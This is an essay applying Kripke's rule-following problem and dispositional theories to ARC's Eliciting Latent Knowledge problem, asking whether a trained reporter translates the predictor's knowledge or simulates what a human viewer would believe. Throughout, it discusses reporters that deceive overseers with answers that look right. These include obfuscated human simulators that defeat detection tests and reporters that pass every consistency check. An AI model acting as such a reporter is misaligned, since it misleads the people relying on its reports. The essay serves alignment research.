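Stated this way, the theorem goes only slightly beyond ARC's remark that the two reporters have identical loss. If a strategy may return anything with a perfect score, and the simulator has a perfect score, then the strategy may return the simulator. The theorem is valuable because it covers uncertain predictions and evaluators of any kind, and shows that greater capability would not help. The simulator in the proof has a correct model of the world, so when it answers "yes" in D, it is not mistaken about the diamond.

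### What the theorem leaves open

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues make the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 does not quite support this, because a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. For example, the starting parameters may determine which of two reporters with the same score gradient descent produces. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. It also cites work by Collin Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on weaker models' faulty labels avoided some of the errors in those labels. Such a bias might favour the direct translator, or it might favour the human simulator, which could be simpler. Either way, a training method isn't necessarily indifferent between two reporters just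 because their loss is identical.

Feedback could also depend on more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing it through interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

The paper's definition of indifference matters for whether the fact about which reporter was trained is unknown or missing. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", its algorithm may output either. An algorithm with fixed starting parameters and data might return the same reporter every time, but the strategy would still be indifferent as long as the developers couldn't tell which reporter it was. If someone then proved that the algorithm always returns the direct translator, the strategy would stop being indifferent, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. The "may" in Theorem 5.2 is therefore about what the developers can rule out.

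This makes the theorem a result about underdetermination. It can't show that there is no fact about which reporter training produced, because the framework defines an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every distribution, including distributions that never occur. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator are therefore already different maps. Someone who accepts premise 2 of the earlier argument, and so recognises no facts beyond the answers so far and the labels, would deny that training has produced any such map. Friedl and colleagues give no argument against this view, because their definition of an agent assumes that premise 2 is false.

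They also assume that there is a fact about what the agent believes, since honesty depends on it, and that the agent's model has the same variables as the developers'. They acknowledge that it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

### How much behaviour rules out

Even if training leaves several agents possible, it may still rule out many predictions about what the agent will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can predict about an agent that acts on a model of the world. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in training. She assumes the agent chooses whatever is best according to its model, and that the model is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.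 She tries to predict what the agent would decide if someone intervened to change one of the variables.

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome is good (1) or bad (0) and depends on both the treatment and the patient's blood pressure $Z$, which is 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which no one can observe. The question is which treatment the AI would choose for people taking a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. Each pair in the table gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

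| Patient type | Usual $Z$ | Outcomes in training | With $Z$ fixed at 1, by model P | With $Z$ fixed at 1, by model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Models P and Q make the same predictions about everything in training. They differ over types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug would change. An AI with model P would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and one with model Q would choose treatment 0. The observer can't tell from what she has seen which model the AI has.

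Sometimes she can do better. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition for ruling out a decision $d^*$ whatever the agent's model, as long as the model fits the training data. With only two possible outcomes and no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when, for some other decision $d$,

$$P_d(Y{=}1,\, Z{=}z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Y{=}1,\, Z{=}z) + P_{d^*}(Z{\neq}z).$$

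Here $Y$ is the patient's outcome and $z$ is the value the intervention sets. The left side is the worst that $d$ could do, if every patient whose $Z$ changes has a bad outcome. The right side is the best that $d^*$ could do, if all those patients have a good one. To rule out treatment 0 in the example, 0.4 would have to exceed 0.2 + 0.6, and to rule out treatment 1, 0.2 would have to exceed 0.4 + 0.6. Neither is true, so neither treatment is ruled out.

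The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training. As the situation's probability in training falls to zero, the left side goes to 0 and the right side to 1, and the observer can't rule out any decision. In the vault example, a false feed good enough to fool every human labeller is such a situation, because the correctly labelled cases contain no examples of it. Bellot and colleagues also show that if the observer knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.

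These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. She doesn't know this about a reporter, which might be aiming at the truth or at the human's verdict. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that pursues a proxy for the observed outcome. In their example, an observer who knows the true goal can conclude that the agent rates treatment 1 at most 0.4 worse than treatment 0. If she knows only that the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases with a good outcome, this bound rises to 0.64. If she knows of no connection between the proxy and the outcome, it rises to 1, which rules nothing out. Friedl and colleagues describe this analysis as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the real goal after the change. But Bellot and colleagues write that the observer needs to know about the correlation only in training.

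Bellot and colleagues write as if either P or Q already governed the medical AI's decisions and the observer could not tell which. They also explain that such a model is only meant to represent the AI's decision-making in a way that tracks its behaviour, and that they are not making claims about its actual cognitive architecture. P and Q track its behaviour so far equally well. If there is already a fact about which of them it has, that fact must be about what the AI would do for a patient on the second drug, even if no such patient ever arrives.

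## What each reporter would say in a case that has not arisen

A reporter that has never met a divergence case may still be disposed to answer one in a particular way, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The argument that there is no fact yet about which reporter we have was based only on the labels and the answers so far. If we also consider dispositions, the two reporters differ in an obvious way. A direct translator is disposed to answer "no" in D and "yes" in E, and a human simulator is disposed to give the opposite answers.

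In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke considered and rejected a proposal of this kind about people. His objections need to be reconsidered here because some depend on human limitations that don't matter for a trained network.

### Plus and quus

Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

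$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The choice of 57 is arbitrary, and as Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, the supposition must be true for some number.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". She might reply that she once gave herself a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But the sceptic can interpret "count" just as oddly as "plus", so some further fact must settle what she meant by the instruction.

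According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and access to every potentially relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find one that favours addition, he concludes that no such fact exists, rather than that it is hidden from her. Kripke didn't claim to be reporting Wittgenstein exactly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes him describing the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke".

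Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, put the puzzle in terms of two people. Don means addition by "plus" and Van means quus. Neither has yet faced a number of 57 or more, so they have behaved alike. The dispositional answer is that they already differ, because if asked for 68 + 57, Don would say 125 and Van would say 5. Our two reporters are in the same position after A, B and C.

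### A network with fixed weights

For a trained network, we can say exactly what the disposition consists in. Let $\theta$ be the reporter's parameters, which researchers often call weights, let $x$ be an input (the first part of a video and a plan), and let $z(x)$ be the predictor's internal state when it processes $x$. If the weights of both parts are fixed and chance plays no role, the reporter's answer to the question about the diamond is

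$$R_\theta(z(x)).$$

A reporter's answer is definite for every input the system can take, whether or not anyone has worked it out, just as two forty-digit numbers have a definite product even if nobody has multiplied them. Two reporters with different weights can agree on A, B and C and give different answers in D. So premise 2 of the earlier argument is false for a network of this kind, because besides the labels and the answers so far, there is a fact about what the reporter would say in D.

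Strictly, there are many such facts, because "D" stands for any theft hidden by a flawless false feed, and each feed is a different input. A reporter's extension is the complete list of inputs with its answer to each. Nobody could write this list out, since even a camera with 100 × 100 black-or-white pixels can produce $2^{10{,}000}$ different pictures, a number with 3,011 digits. But the reporter's weights determine every answer on the list.

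Kripke also considered machines, and objected that a real machine can break down and that only its designer's intentions make a jammed gear count as a fault. A computer running the reporter can fail too, but there would still be a fact about what it would print in D. The owner could check for faults by running the same weights on another computer.

### Finitude, error and the word "should"

Kripke made three objections to the dispositional answer, and they do not carry over to the reporter equally well.

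One objection is that dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. Some numbers are so large that a person would die before grasping them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers, and then the person's dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, found the objection unproven for a similar reason: we accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. But he added that only some idealisations are legitimate. The fact that a tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster doesn't mean that it can. He later turned against the reply, as the Stanford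 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because adding the largest numbers might take a brain the size of the universe, which no human being could have.

This objection is weak when applied to the reporter. The reporter can process D without being changed, since D is no bigger than A, whereas the person would have to become a different sort of creature to add the largest numbers. The objection still applies to videos too long for the system to accept. The weights don't determine whether the reporter would translate those correctly, but the owner will never ask it about them.

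The objection from error is harder to answer. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that she means addition and gets the sum wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer. Boghossian's example is a person who calls horses "horse" but is also disposed to call a horsey-looking cow "horse" on a dark night. A simple dispositional theory implies that her word means *horse or cow* and that she has made no mistake.

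Now suppose that a reporter would answer "no" for 97 of 100 flawless false feeds and "yes" for the other three. It is tempting to call it a direct translator that makes three mistakes. Its dispositions include the three answers as well as the 97, though, and they fit perfectly a rule by which all 100 are right. To count the three as mistakes, we need a reason to set some dispositions aside, and philosophers have suggested several:

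- **Agreement with the community.** On this proposal, a use of a word is correct if it matches what the community is disposed to say. Boghossian objects that a cow that fools one person on a dark night may fool 17,000 others like her. A flawless feed likewise fools everyone who watches it, so this standard would make the human simulator right in D and the direct translator wrong.
- **The conditions of learning.** Fred Dretske gave priority to the conditions in which a person first acquired the word. For the reporter those are the labelled cases, where the two rules agree.
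- **Normal conditions.** Jared Warren counts only what a person would say when sober, rested and clear-headed. The nearest equivalent for a network is working hardware, but the three odd answers come from weights on hardware that works perfectly.

Kripke's remaining objection is that meaning concerns what a person *should* say, while a disposition concerns only what she *would* say. If she meant addition, she should answer 125, even if she is tired and says something else. Philosophers disagree about how much this "should" involves. Boghossian takes it to mean that words have conditions of correct use. Handfield and Bird think that, if we set justification aside, this is the objection about error in another form.

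The owner wants true answers, and by that standard a "yes" in D is wrong whatever gives it, so the standard doesn't help classify the reporter. Classifying it would take a standard that belongs to the reporter, by which its "yes" is either a failed translation or a successful simulation, and dispositions don't provide one. The owner doesn't need such a standard if she only wants to know whether she can rely on the reporter in D, because then it is enough to know what it would say.

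### When the weights are still changing

Developers often keep training a system after they start using it. If the weights are $\theta_0$ today and $\theta_1$ next month, $R_{\theta_0}$ may give "no" for D and $R_{\theta_1}$ may give "yes". There is a fact about what the reporter would say on each date, just as a steel beam can be sound one year and brittle another. We can't learn what the earlier answers were about from the later weights unless we accept temporal externalism.

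In *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, Guardo (2012) argues that a thing's dispositions depend on the properties it has now, not on those it might acquire. His example is an old radio, switched off and tuned to one wavelength. It would receive a different wavelength if someone retuned it, but it isn't now disposed to receive that one when switched on. This gives a reason to reject an argument a developer might make, that today's reporter is really a direct translator because it would answer "no" in D after another month of training. The extra training is like the retuning.

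The question is harder when the case itself changes the weights. Philosophers have studied such situations since C. B. Martin described an "electro-fink" in 1994. This machine is attached to a dead wire and makes it live as soon as a conductor touches it. If something has a disposition whenever it *would* respond in the right way, the dead wire counts as live, since current would flow if a conductor touched it. In David Lewis's reverse example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if its own trigger would remove it.

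In ordinary training, the reporter answers before its weights are updated, so its answer in D reflects the weights it had when D arrived. But suppose that when a video is unfamiliar, the system shows it to several people and briefly trains the reporter on their opinions before the reporter answers. The reporter's present weights give "no" for D. If D came up, though, the false feed would fool the people, and training on their opinions would change the weights so that the reporter answered "yes".

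To deal with finks, Lewis proposed asking what would happen if the thing kept the relevant internal property for long enough. That property is the molecular structure of the glass, or the weights of the reporter. If its weights stayed fixed, the reporter would answer "no", so that is the answer it is disposed to give. Nobody can stop the sorcerer from changing the glass, but a researcher can copy the reporter's weights, switch off the training and run D on the copy.

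Whether this is the right test depends on what we call the reporter. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium with a fail-safe mechanism that will drop boron rods into it if radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and mechanism together are not. Similarly, the weights alone are disposed to answer "no" in D, while the weights together with the training routine are disposed to answer "yes". The owner deals with the whole system, so a reassuring test on a frozen copy could mislead her.

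The reverse can also happen. An iron pot isn't fragile, but it will break when struck if someone has attached a grenade with a sensitive detonator to it. Similarly, if the owner connects a human simulator to an alarm that changes every answer to "no" when it detects tampering, the two together may give the same answer in D as a direct translator would, even though the reporter's own weights would still give "yes".

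Martin and John Heil hoped to use finks to answer the objection from error. On their view, a person who makes a mistake in a sum can still be disposed to add correctly if something interfered. Handfield and Bird accept this when the interference is a sudden loud noise, but not when it is a lasting part of the person, such as a poor memory. In that case, they say, she lacks the disposition. By this reasoning, we can't excuse the reporter's three odd answers as interference with a disposition to translate, because whatever produces them is also part of the weights.

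One part of the network might have the right disposition while another part interferes with it. Handfield and Bird discuss a pocket calculator that can't add eleven-digit numbers because its display and memory are too small, although its processor seems to follow the rule for addition. They ask what justifies choosing the processor rather than the processor and memory together. They call this the "privileging problem" and think it may have an answer, but they don't offer one.

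### Answers drawn at random

Many language models don't simply give the answer they score highest. They draw an answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Suppose the reporter scores "no" higher than "yes" in D by an amount $g$. A common rule is

$$P(\text{no}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}},$$

where $T$, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. If $g$ is 0.85, the probability of "no" is about 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.85 at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 1.

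Before D arises, the reporter has a definite probability of giving each answer, but there may be no fact about which answer it would give. With a 0.70 probability of "no" at a temperature of 1, it would answer "no" three times in a row only about a third of the time. This doesn't make its dispositions contradictory. Handfield and Bird doubt that a thing could be disposed both to do something and not to do it in the same circumstances, but they find this much less implausible for probabilistic dispositions. If the predictor is certain that the diamond is gone and the human would be certain that it is there, a probability of 0.70 fits neither a pure direct translator nor a pure human simulator.

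The temperature isn't part of the weights, so we again have to say what the reporter includes. The same weights will almost certainly answer "no" at one temperature but do so unreliably at another. Computers usually compute random numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number, called the seed. If we count the seed as part of the system, there is a fact about which answer it would give in D after all.

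### If no divergence case ever comes

If the reporter's weights are fixed, its dispositions don't depend on whether a divergence case ever arises. Its value for D is the same whether many thieves fake feeds or none ever does. On Jackman's temporal externalism, by contrast, the matter would stay open.

A researcher could run a test even in a world without thieves, because an input is only an array of numbers and the researcher can make one up that describes a theft and a false feed. The input counts as a divergence case only if the predictor would represent the theft when given it, but this too depends on weights that already exist.

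The answer may still be hard to know. Suppose the owner checks 10,000 plans and records the reporter's answers. One of the plans is a case of D, and the reporter says "yes". The forecast video shows a diamond, so everyone who reads the record agrees. A direct translator would not have given that answer, but nobody notices, because a human can't tell from the video or the plan that the diamond would be gone.

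A "no" would be easier to notice because it contradicts the video. The owner might investigate and discover the theft, or she might attribute the answer to a fault. People are therefore least likely to question the answers that reveal a human simulator. Staging D avoids this problem because the owner removes the diamond herself and knows where it is. But she learns only about the kinds of tampering she can think of, and a predictor may forecast the results of kinds she can't.

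### Teaching language models to add

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. A model's training data correspond to a person's past sums. Success on those data and on any finite set of further tests doesn't establish that the model has acquired the rule for new cases. Barman, Naim and Asher conclude that researchers should also test whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the problems get larger.

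They consider the reply that a model has dispositions that extend to new cases, and ask in response how you know that you have a disposition to add and not to "quadd". They also ask what justifies assuming that new cases will resemble the training data.

Both questions concern what we know. Asking how we know that Don is disposed to say 125 gives us no reason to think he lacks a disposition either way. Kripke's sceptic made a stronger claim, because he let the speaker know all the facts about herself and still denied that any of them determined what she meant. Barman and colleagues make a similar claim at one point, when they say that no further fact determines the correct extension if meaning is purely a matter of use. But their reply to the appeal to dispositions doesn't support that claim. On that reply, there is still a fact about what a network with fixed weights would answer in D, but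 we don't know what it is.

The team's experiments show that it would be unsafe to guess that fact from success in training. They trained existing language models on 50,000 addition problems with numbers of up to $n$ digits, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Some models learned from ordinary text, while for others the researchers added information about each number's value or marked which digits belonged in the same column. Each result is an average over three training runs.

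| Model | $n$ | Help with numbers | Up to $n$ digits | $n+1$ or $n+2$ | $n+3$ or $n+4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | None | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | Value added | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | None | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Value added | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Columns marked | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
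| Lucie-7B | 30 | None | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | Value added | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Marking the columns helped most with the longest numbers, even though the marks include no instructions for carrying. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the test combines two difficulties, representing longer numbers and adding them. The models are also small, and the team says that tools or step-by-step training might extend the range. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well the best current systems can add.

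The plus/quus problem doesn't predict this collapse, although they say it does. The sceptic could ask the same question about a model that added perfectly at every length anyone tried. The experiments matter here because they show that networks that do almost perfectly within their training range can behave very differently just outside it.

In a further experiment, the team wrote out a rule for column-by-column addition in the prompt and asked larger models to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 correct to none. Qwen3-32B recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers. For 55,900 + 40,560, its recorded steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. So a correct answer is poor evidence that a model followed the rule it was given.

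With an extra assumption, very few examples can determine a function. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions on lists where the result is the same whether one removes chosen items before or after applying the function, and likewise for replacing items with others. If such a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must reverse every list.

Something similar would work for the vault. If we knew that the reporter's answer never changes when we alter the picture but leave the diamond where it is, D would have to get the same answer as B ("no") and E the same answer as A ("yes"). If we knew instead that its answer never changes when we move the diamond but leave the observations alone, D would have to match A and E would have to match B. Together with the labelled cases, either condition would determine all the reporter's answers, but to know which condition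 holds, we would already have to know how the reporter answers in D and E. Lewis and colleagues likewise concede that a sceptic could question their conditions.

### Reporters that match neither description

Quus follows one rule below 57 and another from 57 upwards. The models that learned to add computed less regular functions. Qwen3-32B always gave its highest-scoring output in these tests, so its answers didn't depend on chance, and it got 39 of the 35-digit sums right and 61 wrong. The function it computed has a definite extension, but nobody had named it beforehand. It differs from addition, and also from a function that matches addition up to a certain length and then gives a fixed answer.

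In divergence cases, a reporter might usually answer "no", as the direct translator would, when the thief has put something in front of the lens, and "yes", as the human simulator would, when he has altered the camera's software. Suppose it agrees with the direct translator in 95% of lens cases and 10% of software cases. If four-fifths of divergence cases involve the lens, it agrees with the direct translator in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78% of them and with the human simulator in the other 22%. If only one-fifth involve the lens, it agrees with the direct translator in 27%. Which of the two it more closely resembles therefore depends on how often thieves use each method, even though the reporter is the same in both calculations.

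So the comparison with a tossed coin is half right. With fixed weights and no random sampling, the outcome is settled before anyone looks, but it needn't be one of the two we had in mind. The weights determine what this reporter would say about every false feed, but they don't make it a direct translator that does badly on software tampering or a human simulator that happens to be good at spotting things on lenses, unless something other than its answers favours one description.

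## How each reporter computes its answer

If a reporter answers "no" for 97 flawless false feeds and "yes" for the other three, its answers alone give us no reason to call the three mistakes, but how it computed them might. Suppose it finds the diamond in the predictor's state for every feed and converts the position into a human term, but in three cases a rounding error puts the diamond just inside the vault wall. Then it translated all 100 times and got three translations wrong. If it instead worked out what a viewer would believe in those three cases, its answers would be the same, but we would call it partly a simulator.

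From the start, ARC defined the two reporters by what they take from the predictor and what they do with it. Both answer "yes" in case A, but they already differ there if facts about computation count. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out using such facts, because it covers only training that selects a reporter by its behaviour.

### Penalising the human simulator

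Christiano and colleagues tried to find a difference in computation that training could use to select between the reporters. They considered penalizing various features of the reporter's parameters or computation. Any of these penalties could make training favor one of two reporters with equal loss.

Complexity is one candidate for telling the two reporters apart. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Which reporter takes longer to describe depends on the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human's model takes 5,000 parameters to describe, and that translation takes 200 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's terms and the human's. With ten layers, translation needs 2,000 parameters, so a complexity penalty favours the direct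 translator. With thirty, it needs 6,000, and the penalty favours the human simulator. The same thing happens in ARC's Game of Life example, where the translator has to store the full cell pattern of every object. As objects get larger, those patterns grow faster than the human's rules for how objects behave.

Computation time has a similar weakness. The human simulator must run inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has done. But in a predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes, translation may require consulting many of them, and human inference may be easy in the cases people can label. Harder cases wouldn't necessarily help, because a case that requires breaking a cipher could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and his co-authors can't rule out a training set on which the direct translator is reliably faster,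 so they consider this idea more hopeful than the last. Speed is only a by-product of the procedure, though. If human inference took less computation, the preference could reverse even though neither reporter's procedure had changed.

A third proposal is closer to the definitions. ARC considered penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own computation. The predictor computes the forecast video last, so a reporter that depends on the video reads a variable that is produced late. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and much later the screen tears. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear.

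In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. When he has finished with the camera, the predictor may not have computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it has computed that no viewer will believe he did. A reporter that follows the "either" rule can then stop and answer "yes", so it receives a lower penalty than the direct translator. The penalty reflects a real difference between the two reporters that ARC defined, and it counts against a simulator that waits for the whole video, but it also favors a reporter that is neither of them.

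ARC also considered what would happen if each reporter were attached to a different predictor. A direct translator might check for a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give gibberish with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the nodes for the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and training could penalise reporters that do. But a human simulator could first check that it is connected to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers otherwise. This check adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics with a few laws and a vast number of atoms would be. A simulator with the check also works with only one predictor, so the penalty doesn't distinguish simulating from translating.

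A related proposal was to compare answers across many inputs. If the reporter describes tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical case where the tampering is harder to see, people might suspect it of simulating them. But a reporter could give answers that pass every consistency check a human can apply, and then this method would find no difference. Christiano and his co-authors suspect that there is always some way to do this, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that it would always take little computation.

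Entrants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize contest suggested looking for a model of a human inside the reporter, for example by testing whether a second AI could use the reporter's internal activity to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that the reporter might be an obfuscated human simulator, which performs the same inference as an ordinary one but in a scrambled form that no one can adapt to another task. The test wouldn't detect such a reporter, even though it simulates a human.

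### Changing one variable

Researchers can test more directly what a reporter's answer depends on by changing something inside the network. In case A, the predictor's diamond variable is set to "in the room" and its forecast video shows the diamond. A researcher runs the predictor on A, overwrites the diamond variable with "gone", leaves the forecast video unchanged, and asks the reporter whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator switches to "no" because it reads the variable that changed. The human simulator still answers "yes" because the video and the actions haven't changed.

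The researcher has to hold the video fixed when changing the diamond variable, because otherwise the predictor would recompute everything that depends on the diamond and forecast an empty pedestal, and both reporters would answer "no". The opposite intervention leaves the diamond variable unchanged and replaces the forecast video with one of an empty pedestal. The table also includes the two rules that combine the reporters.

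| Change made in case A | Direct translator | Human simulator | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond variable set to "gone", video held fixed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Video set to an empty pedestal, diamond variable held fixed | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last two rows contain the same answers as cases D and E. The researcher may therefore seem to have only built a divergence case inside the network, and to have learned no more than a staged theft would have shown.

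That is partly right, because the researcher has manufactured the case. After the first intervention, the predictor's state combines a missing diamond, a working camera and a picture of a diamond. No input would produce that combination, because in D the predictor also represents the false feed that explains the picture. But the reporter's weights already determined how it would respond to that state, just as they determined its answer to every ordinary input.

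The intervention can also distinguish the two reporters when no input could. Suppose the laws of nature made it impossible to fool the vault's camera. The direct translator and the human simulator would then agree on every input that could arise, so no staged theft could separate them. Overwriting the diamond variable would still separate them, because it creates a state that no input could produce and only the direct translator reads that variable.

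*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common intervention methods push networks outside their natural range of states. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that never operate otherwise and misleadingly confirm a researcher's hypothesis.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a toy network, due to Makelov and colleagues, that stores its input $x$ as the three numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is always $x$ and comes entirely from the third number. The first number equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

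On the inputs 1 and 3, the network's states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). A researcher who thinks that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the input might copy only the part of the state along that direction from the second run into the first. The state becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as predicted, although the direction leaves out the third number, the only one that normally affects the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* also records a reply by Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful.

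A human simulator might likewise contain an unused connection from the diamond variable to its answer. If overwriting the variable made the simulator answer "no", a researcher might wrongly conclude that it was a direct translator. Checking the same connection in a staged theft would help, because the predictor then reaches its state in the ordinary way, without any overwriting.

The test also assumes that the researcher knows which of the predictor's numbers represent the diamond. These are labeled in ARC's Bayes net, but in a real network someone has to find them, and anyone who could do this for every human concept would already have the translation the reporter was supposed to learn. Abram Demski's prize entry tried to avoid this problem by letting the reporter define the intervention. Training would look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer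 "no", let the predictor recompute what follows, and have people judge whether the reporter's other answers then made sense. ARC found that a human simulator could pass by checking one fixed part of the predictor's state for interference, treating any interference as a coded message such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answering as a human would under that supposition.

### Reporters that are neither

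ARC's definitions describe two procedures, but several of the reporters in its counterexamples use neither, including the one that stops early. In case A, that reporter might stop because it finds the diamond in the predictor's state before it has computed what a viewer would believe. For the thief who disables the camera first, it stops because of what the viewer would believe. It follows the same rule in both cases, but works like a direct translator in the first and like a human simulator in the second.

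The reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed arose as a counterexample to prize entries that rewarded reporters for giving variable answers, on the theory that a direct translator's answers would vary with events the camera doesn't show. This reporter computes how likely the human would think each possible answer is, then uses the predictor's state to pick an answer with that probability. In the earlier example, where a human who saw the diamond on screen put the chance of theft at about one in 9,000, it would report a theft in about one in 9,000 such cases, whether or not the diamond had been stolen. If it were asked which of two guards was on duty off camera, and the human thought each equally likely, it would name each about half the time.

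This reporter's answers depend on the predictor's whole state, including the variables for the diamond and the guards. Overwriting the variable for the guards might well change its answer, but overwriting an irrelevant variable would be just as likely to change it. A reporter counts as translating only if its answer changes to match what the variable represents, so a single successful intervention is weak evidence of translation.

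The predictor may already contain a model of the people who watch the video. A reporter could then look up the variable for what the human will conclude and put that into words. It would give a human simulator's answers without simulating human inference itself, by performing the same operation as a direct translator on a different variable. Christiano and colleagues don't concentrate on this case because they expect a reporter that models humans by itself to be harder to prevent. But the case shows that to tell a translator from a simulator, we have to know what the variable it reads represents as well as what kind of operation it performs.

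The prize results describe reporters that mix translation and simulation, depending on how the predictor works. A predictor might learn a new way to represent some situations and keep its old way for others. If translating the new representation is complicated, training might add a human simulator for those situations only. This could explain the reporter that answered correctly when a thief covered the lens but went wrong when he altered the camera's software. If the predictor represents lenses and software in different ways, the reporter may translate one and simulate a viewer for the other. We could then say exactly when it translates and when it simulates, and the question of which it "really" is would have no further answer.

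A trained network may not divide up even that neatly. Christiano and his co-authors expect a real predictor to use shortcuts, different models for different situations, and internal learning. If a reporter works the same way, each answer may come from many small influences, some from the diamond variable and some from what a viewer would see. Its weights would still determine every answer and the effect of every intervention, but neither "human simulator" nor "direct translator" would describe it accurately.

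### Is the procedure only an interpretation?

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which procedure a physical machine carries out. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that there is little or no such fact. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) reports that Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open physical system carries out every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. An automaton is a machine that steps through a list of states by fixed rules. Searle held that any sufficiently complex object runs any program under some description.

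To apply Putnam's method to the reporter, suppose that in case A its hardware passes through three physical states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, before it prints "yes". If we label these states "reads the diamond's position", "converts it into a human term" and "answers", in that order, then the hardware has run the direct translator. But we could equally label them "reads the video", "works out what a viewer would believe" and "answers", in which case it has run the human simulator. The same method would let us describe a cooling rock as running either one.

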